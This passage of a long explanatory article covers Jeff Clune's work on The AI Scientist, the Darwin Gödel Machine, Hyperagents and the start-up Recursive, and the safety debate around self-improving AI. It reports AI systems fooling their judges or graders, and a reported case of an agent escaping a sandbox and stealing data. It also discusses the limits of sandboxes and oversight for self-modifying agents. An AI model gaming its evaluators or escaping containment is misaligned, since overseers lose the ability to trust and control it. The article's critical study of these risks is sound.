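It then searches a tree of experiments. Each node is one version of the code with its results, and the system develops several nodes at once. If a node crashes or produces a misleading chart, the system may try to repair it. Otherwise it picks a promising node and tries to improve it. The search has four stages: getting a basic experiment to work, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research plan, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best node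 as the starting point for the next.

Yamada and colleagues cite research on open-endedness, including Clune's, as an inspiration. The tree search lets the system back out of a dead end, but it keeps less than POET, which held on to 20 courses and moved walkers between them. The tree search continues from a single winner after each stage, so an unpromising experiment has little chance of proving useful later.

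The team tested version 2 on human reviewers at an ICLR workshop in 2025. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for disappointing or unexpected results in deep learning. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test, and UBC's research ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew beforehand that some submissions might come from an AI, though not which ones, and they could decline to review them. The team had promised to withdraw any accepted paper.

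The team submitted three of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45 per cent. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance. The team withdrew all three.

The successful paper tested a way to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as longer sums made from operations they had already seen. The method added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse. Reviewers liked the clear account of a failure, though they wanted a better reason for expecting the idea to work. An editorial in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions!* (2026) called the finding "underwhelming" and said the interesting part was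 how the work was done.

When Yamada and colleagues checked the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, so the overlap could seriously distort a study of generalisation. Workshop reviewers judge the manuscript, so they would not normally catch such an error. The team still considered the paper good enough for a workshop, but thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

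People also did more of the work than "fully AI-generated" might suggest. The system produced about 40 ideas, half of them after the team changed the prompt to encourage practical applications. The team picked three ideas, ran each several times, and chose the best manuscript from each set. Nobody edited the code or the text. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work to submit, and they point out that the system would have produced the chosen papers even if nobody had selected them.

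That is a good answer to the charge that people secretly wrote the papers, but it does not show how often the system produces an acceptable paper, which the team says it was not trying to measure. Choosing a promising idea and recognising a sound result are also much of a scientist's job. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, so one success among three hand-picked papers is a modest result.

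### What the Nature paper added

On 25 March 2026, *Nature* published a paper covering both versions. The workshop test was already a year old, so most of the new evidence came from a rebuilt automated reviewer. The reviewer used a newer model, o4-mini, which wrote five reviews of each paper and combined them into a decision.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the reviewer was merely remembering decisions from its training data. Its balanced accuracy was 69 per cent on papers from 2017 to 2024, which it might have seen, and 66 per cent on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. Humans had scored 66 per cent. Memory therefore explains little of the reviewer's performance. However, it was even more lenient with the 2025 papers, accepting 52 per cent of those that had been rejected, three times the human rate.

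The team used this reviewer to compare papers written with different language models, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025. Newer models wrote better papers, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Papers also improved when the tree search had more computing power. On average, papers from the latest models came close to workshop standard.

A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, so leniency weakens this comparison less than it weakens claims about meeting a conference's standard. But newer models may have become better at writing what another language model likes, and Dharna and colleagues collected several cases of AI systems that fooled the model or person judging them. The team's inspection of the code behind the workshop papers is better evidence about the quality of the science, but it covers only three papers.

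In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune said that the AI Scientist could, with more research, lead to "entire scientific communities of AI agents" whose discoveries build on one another. This would be the kind of open-ended process he has wanted since 2019. The *Nature* paper does not test this possibility, and so far the system can only do experiments that run on a computer.

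### Borrowed ideas and crowded journals

A language model that has read thousands of papers may reproduce an idea without citing its source. *What counts as plagiarism?*, a 2025 news feature, reports that AI researcher Byeongjun Park learned that a manuscript by The AI Scientist had used methods from one of his papers without credit. The team had posted the manuscript online as one of its examples, clearly marked as AI-generated.

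Other systems have the same problem. *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, a small study cited in lecture slides from Agents4Science, judged 24 per cent of a set of AI-generated research proposals to be plagiarised. The AI Scientist team replied to such criticism that many of the missing citations were omissions that human authors also make. The comparison is fair, but The AI Scientist has a separate step for finding earlier work, which failed in these cases.

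Hidden mistakes in the experiments may be harder to deal with. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, including The AI Scientist-v2, for faults such as leaks between training and test data and the selective reporting of good results. They found several, and people could detect them much better with the code and logs than with the finished paper alone. Sakana AI has published the code for both versions, so this kind of checking is possible, but few reviewers have time to do it.

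Time is also the main worry about peer review. Jevin West, a researcher quoted in *How to build an AI Scientist*, called the system a remarkable technological achievement but warned that journals could be flooded with papers of modest originality. Lu and colleagues had warned of the same danger in 2024. They want authors to label AI-generated papers, and they withdrew their own to avoid setting a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules. Labels would help readers, but a reviewer would still have to spend hours on a paper that cost $15 to make, and anyone using the public code dishonestly could leave the label off.

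Lu and colleagues also warned in the 2024 paper that a system like this, given access to a robotic biology laboratory and instructions to find interesting materials, could create a new virus or poison before anyone stepped in. They called on the field to make the safe control of such systems an immediate priority, but also proposed extending the system to biology and chemistry if this could be done safely. The *Nature* paper repeats the call for safety research and cites Clune's 2020 work with Ecoffet and Lehman. Neither paper offers a method for keeping a more capable version under control.

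### Forecasts and open questions

In 2024 the team expected better language models to remove many of the system's faults, but left open whether AI could produce important new ideas. Newer models score higher in the *Nature* paper, which gives the forecast some support. Lu and colleagues also cite a finding that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every seven months, which they take as a sign that many failures in writing and debugging code may soon disappear. They are less sure that confident errors will, and these could keep people from trusting the system's papers. They still could not say to what extent AI can make great conceptual leaps.

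The AI Scientist's papers depend on experiments, so a reader who wants to trust one still has to check the code. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof can settle whether an idea is right.

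## Self-improving agents and the founding of Recursive, 2025 to 2026

Answers in programming, as in mathematics, can often be checked, because anyone can run a program and see whether it passes a test. Clune and his colleagues used such tests to build agents that design other agents, and then agents that redesign themselves. An agent here is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a file editor, and work through a task in several steps.

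Clune introduced Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a project led by Shengran Hu, on X on 19 August 2024 with the question "Can AI agents design better AI agents?" In ADAS, a "meta agent" writes new agents in code, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write the next ones. A good discovery improves the agents it designs, but the meta agent's own code never changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

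On 30 May 2025 Clune announced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), in which the designer and the agent it improves are the same program. The name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's older idea of a "Gödel machine", which rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a real AI system in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

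A run starts with one simple coding agent that can execute commands and edit files. The system then repeats four steps 80 times.

1. **Choose.** It picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of working offspring lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. **Edit.** The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
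3. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it passes this stage, it attempts more.
4. **Keep.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of changes to existing Python software, up from 20 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were fairly ordinary. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

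The DGM changed only the program around the language model, which for most of the work was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The changes also helped with other models. When the team substituted the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

The SWE-bench score probably overstates the system's ability a little, because the same tasks guided the search. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, which is still more than twice the starting score.

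Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. With a fixed meta agent, as in ADAS, scores rose early and then levelled off. Without the archive, each agent had to build on the latest working version, so one bad edit held back all later agents. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. POET's walkers had similarly benefited from detours.

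All the agents ran in a sandbox with time limits and limited network access. The researchers monitored the code changes, and the archive recorded each agent's parent. They found no harmful behaviour. The agents could not edit the benchmarks or the rules for choosing parents. But the researchers warned that if a benchmark fails to measure safety, optimising for it could make a fault worse with each generation. Their proposals for later work included a part of the system that could halt the rest and that the agents could never modify.

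### Hyperagents

The DGM relied on the fact that editing its own code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. An agent that learns to write better poems gains no such benefit. The DGM also used a step written by people to turn test results into instructions for the next edit. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, criticised self-improving agents in general for relying on fixed loops of this kind.

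In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including its own code. Jenny Zhang, the first author of both papers, led the project during an internship at Meta, and Clune gave feedback on it.

The team tried hyperagents on two jobs outside programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

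| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The gain on paper review looks larger than it is because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, while random guessing would be right about half the time. A fairer comparison is with the reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2, which scored 0.630, or with the hand-adapted DGM. Hyperagents scored higher than the hand-adapted DGM on both jobs, but the difference could be due to chance. So the main advance is that people no longer had to adapt the system to each job.

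Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the system had learned anything general about how to improve. They froze meta agents from these runs and had them build agents that grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. After 50 rounds the best agents reached 0.630, while the median with the original meta agent was still 0.0. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the full benefit, and transferring only the task agent gave little. The transferred meta agents had written themselves tools for tracking scores and a memory for recording what had worked and why.

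This is the best evidence in Clune's work that a system can get better at improving, but it does not show that the improvement speeds up, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When the researchers let the meta agents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

They kept the tests and the main rules for choosing parents fixed, partly for safety, but they call letting the agents change them a promising direction. They also warn that safeguards such as sandboxes may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable.

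Another team, with researchers from Cambridge, NVIDIA and elsewhere, has already let the tests change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves agents together with the AI reviewers that grade them. A new reviewer takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks it had not seen, compared with 75 per cent for a similar system with a fixed evaluator and 68.8 per cent for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in a standard set-up. An AI can therefore usefully take over part of the grading, at least while it is itself checked against a fixed outside standard.

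### The founding of Recursive

Clune co-founded Recursive in January 2026. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and another co-founder is Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind. When the company launched on 13 May, Clune wrote on X that its purpose was to create "AI that safely conducts experiments on how to improve itself". He linked this to his 2019 paper and said it would "likely be the fastest path".

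In its launch text, Recursive dropped the word "likely" and stated that the fastest path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "will be realized by AI that recursively improves itself". In 2019 Clune had presented the idea only as a bet. The company plans to automate AI research first and then apply the method to every other science.

Investors put $650 million into Recursive at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Pratty had earlier relayed reports of a smaller round, $500 million at $4 billion, when the company had about 20 staff. GV, Google's venture capital arm, co-led the investment and argued in *Recursive Superintelligence* that because AI is made of code and can now write code, it can improve itself. The DGM shows that this works for the program around a model, but Zhang and colleagues had left out training a new model because it takes so much computing power.

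Recursive is now buying that power from Amazon Web Services. On 28 July Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million agreement for Recursive to run its research system there for several years. If Recursive pays the whole amount, it comes to nearly two-thirds of the $650 million.

The same announcement summarised the company's first public results. Recursive's system had set records on three benchmarks, NanoChat, the NanoGPT Speedrun and SOL-ExecBench, and one of the records it beat was one that people had worked on for two years. The speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It is real AI research with a clear score, but a trick that speeds up a small model may not help a large one. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 unassisted attempts at a version of the speedrun by 18 models, raises the same doubt about whether such methods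 would be used in real training.

In October the company released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Recursive's own AI did much of the work of building it. Flint is an example of AI making AI, but the process would be recursive only if Flint, or something the system learned while making it, helped build a better successor. Nine days before the release, Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026) had reported that no company had yet done this and that Recursive had shown no verifiable results. The claim about results seems too harsh given the three benchmark records, but those records don't contradict the claim about recursion.

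Clune also continued to present the scientific case in a plenary talk on 18 August at the artificial life conference in Waterloo, Ontario. ALIFE (2026) listed the talk as "The AI Scientific Revolution will be Driven by Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms". His abstract, *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026), describes a long-standing quest for agents that can "truly keep innovating and learning forever" and lists OMNI among the recent work he would cover.

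### What Recursive has promised on safety

Recursive wrote at its launch that it "will prioritize safety" and must make sure its system helps humanity flourish. Clune adds in an essay on his website that the company will expand its safety work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful.

These are statements of intent. Neither sets aside a share of the budget for safety, provides for outside audits, or names a result that would make the company stop, so an outsider would find it hard to show that Recursive had broken either promise. The safeguards in the two research papers are more specific, but they applied to particular experiments and do not bind the company.

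The Science article was more concrete. In it, Clune and his co-authors asked large technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That request may not strictly apply to a start-up, but Clune and his co-founders could adopt the figure.

### The case for building it

*Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* is Clune's fullest answer to people who ask why he does this work. He writes that he has lost sleep over the question and tells readers who worry about AI safety, "I am one of you." He gives three reasons for doing the work.

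The first is that he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and give everyone an almost free personal education. Whether this justifies the risk depends on how likely the worst outcome is, and the essay gives no probability. It mentions "tremendous risks" but not human extinction, and Clune does not say how large a chance of extinction he would accept. If superintelligence were delayed, people would die whom earlier cures could have saved, but extinction would also destroy all the benefits.

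His second reason, which extends one he gave for publishing the AI-GA paper, is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. But every competing company can make the same argument. It is strongest for a builder who makes the technology safer than it would otherwise have been, which is hard to check without specific commitments.

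Clune's third, newer reason is that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer by finding its faults automatically. He cites Rainbow Teaming, in which an algorithm searches for many different prompts that make a model misbehave, so that developers can train the model to resist them. In an interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, Socher describes two AIs that evolve together, one attacking and the other becoming "safer and safer". He says all the major labs now use the idea.

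This is useful, and people testing by hand could not cover as many kinds of attack. The weak point of such a search is the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Dharna, Clune and their colleagues reported that one search of this type learned to fool its judge instead of finding unsafe answers. A search may also stop finding faults while some remain.

### The case against

The most direct worry is about human oversight, and Clune's co-authors share it. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them. Both of their papers rely on sandboxes, which can fail. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a protected test environment, reached the internet and stolen data from another AI company. Nobody discovered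 this for several days.

Other critics object to the goal itself. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Some AI developers also want to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in September to pace the development of frontier AI and gave recursive self-improvement as one of his reasons, according to Newsroom America.

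Competition makes slowing down harder. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes companies including Anthropic and OpenAI racing to automate AI research while the people building it fear that progress will soon accelerate violently. Huxiu counted more than $3 billion invested in self-improvement start-ups in half a year, including $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence and $1 billion for Discovery Loop. It reported that investors who worry about diminishing returns from larger training runs see self-improvement as the next source of growth. A company that has raised money on that expectation would find it expensive to stop, even if its founders were concerned about safety.

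Researchers have had a smaller version of the same argument. Clune gave a talk at ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, listed as *Invited Talk 5* (2026), and a paper he co-wrote won the workshop's outstanding paper award. The outlet Foom asked the organisers why their proposal and website said so little about safety. Mingchen Zhuge, the main contact, agreed that they could make the emphasis clearer, but said the field was at an early stage and the organisers wanted to encourage many kinds of methods. He added that research on safety would be very welcome.

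On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Clune, who had advised Bengio's non-profit LawZero, recommends nearly the opposite in his essay. He wants "the best and brightest minds, especially those who care about AI safety", to work on the technology.

Their advice conflicts over what a careful researcher changes by joining a company. If careful researchers can influence what the company builds and when it stops, their departure leaves the work to people who care less. Leaving would be the better choice if they mainly add talent and credibility to a race they cannot influence. The public copy of Clune's account predates Bengio's piece, so it contains no reply.

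### Will self-improvement run away?

The argument matters less if self-improving AI is a long way off. Clune has tended to answer doubts about how soon it will arrive by pointing to how fast AI has improved. His "hitting a wall" post of September 2025 replied to the company Luma's advertisement of Ray3 as the world's first reasoning video model. Video models had clearly improved a great deal since the bouncing ball he remembered, but that does not show whether AI can do research on itself.

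In 2026 he similarly told Schlak that self-improving AI is now where image generation was a decade ago, and that solutions exist for all the obstacles but need refining. One difference is that checking whether an AI has made a sound discovery takes much more work than seeing whether a picture looks real, which anyone can do.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that this checking is "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". An AI that cannot tell whether its last change was good may get stuck after a single loop. Yang said people also still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

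Evidence from inside a leading company suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical of the idea, but he describes a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that in one year Anthropic had made about two years' progress at its earlier pace. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and that it redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, doubling the pace of research is a large effect but not yet a runaway process, in which each gain would speed up the next.

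Clune told Schlak that he sees about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. This implies that he thinks it will probably not arrive before mid-2028, which is closer to Yang's view than the company's launch text suggests. But if it does arrive within two years, Recursive will have little time to turn its intentions on safety into commitments that outsiders can check.
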